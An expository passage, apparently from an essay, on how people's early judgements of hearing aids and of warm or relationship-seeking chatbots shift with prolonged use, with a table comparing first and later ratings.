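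Past use may also affect how people see a new system. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their impressions of it had moved closer to how they saw their own companions. They might have carried a habit over from one system to the other, or some people might think well of any chatbot they get to know.

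### Early answers can be wrong in either direction

A developer who knew how first impressions usually change could correct for the change. The table compares the results of the hearing aid studies with those of Kirk and colleagues' trial.

| What people judged | Change with use | First answer, compared with later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, among new wearers with greater hearing loss | Preferred gain rose over a year or more | Too low |
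| Extra treble, in Munro and Lutman's study | No significant change in 24 weeks | About the same |
| Engagingness of relationship-seeking chatbots | Fell over 20 sessions | Too high |
| Engagingness of relationship-avoiding chatbots | Rose over 20 sessions | Too low |
| Helpfulness of both kinds | Stable | About the same |

The closest equivalent to preferred gain is the level of warmth that people rate most highly. That level must have fallen during the month, because ratings of warm versions fell while ratings of cold ones rose. For some new hearing aid wearers, preferred gain rises instead. An audiologist may be right to assume that Ruth will come to accept more gain than she first asks for, but a chatbot developer who assumed the same about warmth would make the product worse.

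A more promising rule is that first reactions of every kind fade. Ruth's dislike of treble would weaken, and so would a user's delight in a friendly chatbot or boredom with a plain one. This rule predicts the right direction of change in three rows of the table, but the amount of fading varies too much for a single correction. The warm chatbots lost 62% of their advantage in four weeks, while Munro and Lutman's participants still preferred less treble after six months. The rule also predicts the wrong direction for agreeable chatbots, since people felt increasingly understood by them. Developers would have to estimate the correction separately for each product and each question, using data from people who keep the same version for months.

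They would also have to decide which later answer to predict. After a month with a warm chatbot, people found it less engaging than at first but were more inclined to seek AI companionship than people who had used a cold one. A company correcting for the loss of engagement would make the chatbot less warm, but one that wanted to satisfy the stronger wish for companionship would have a reason to keep it warm.
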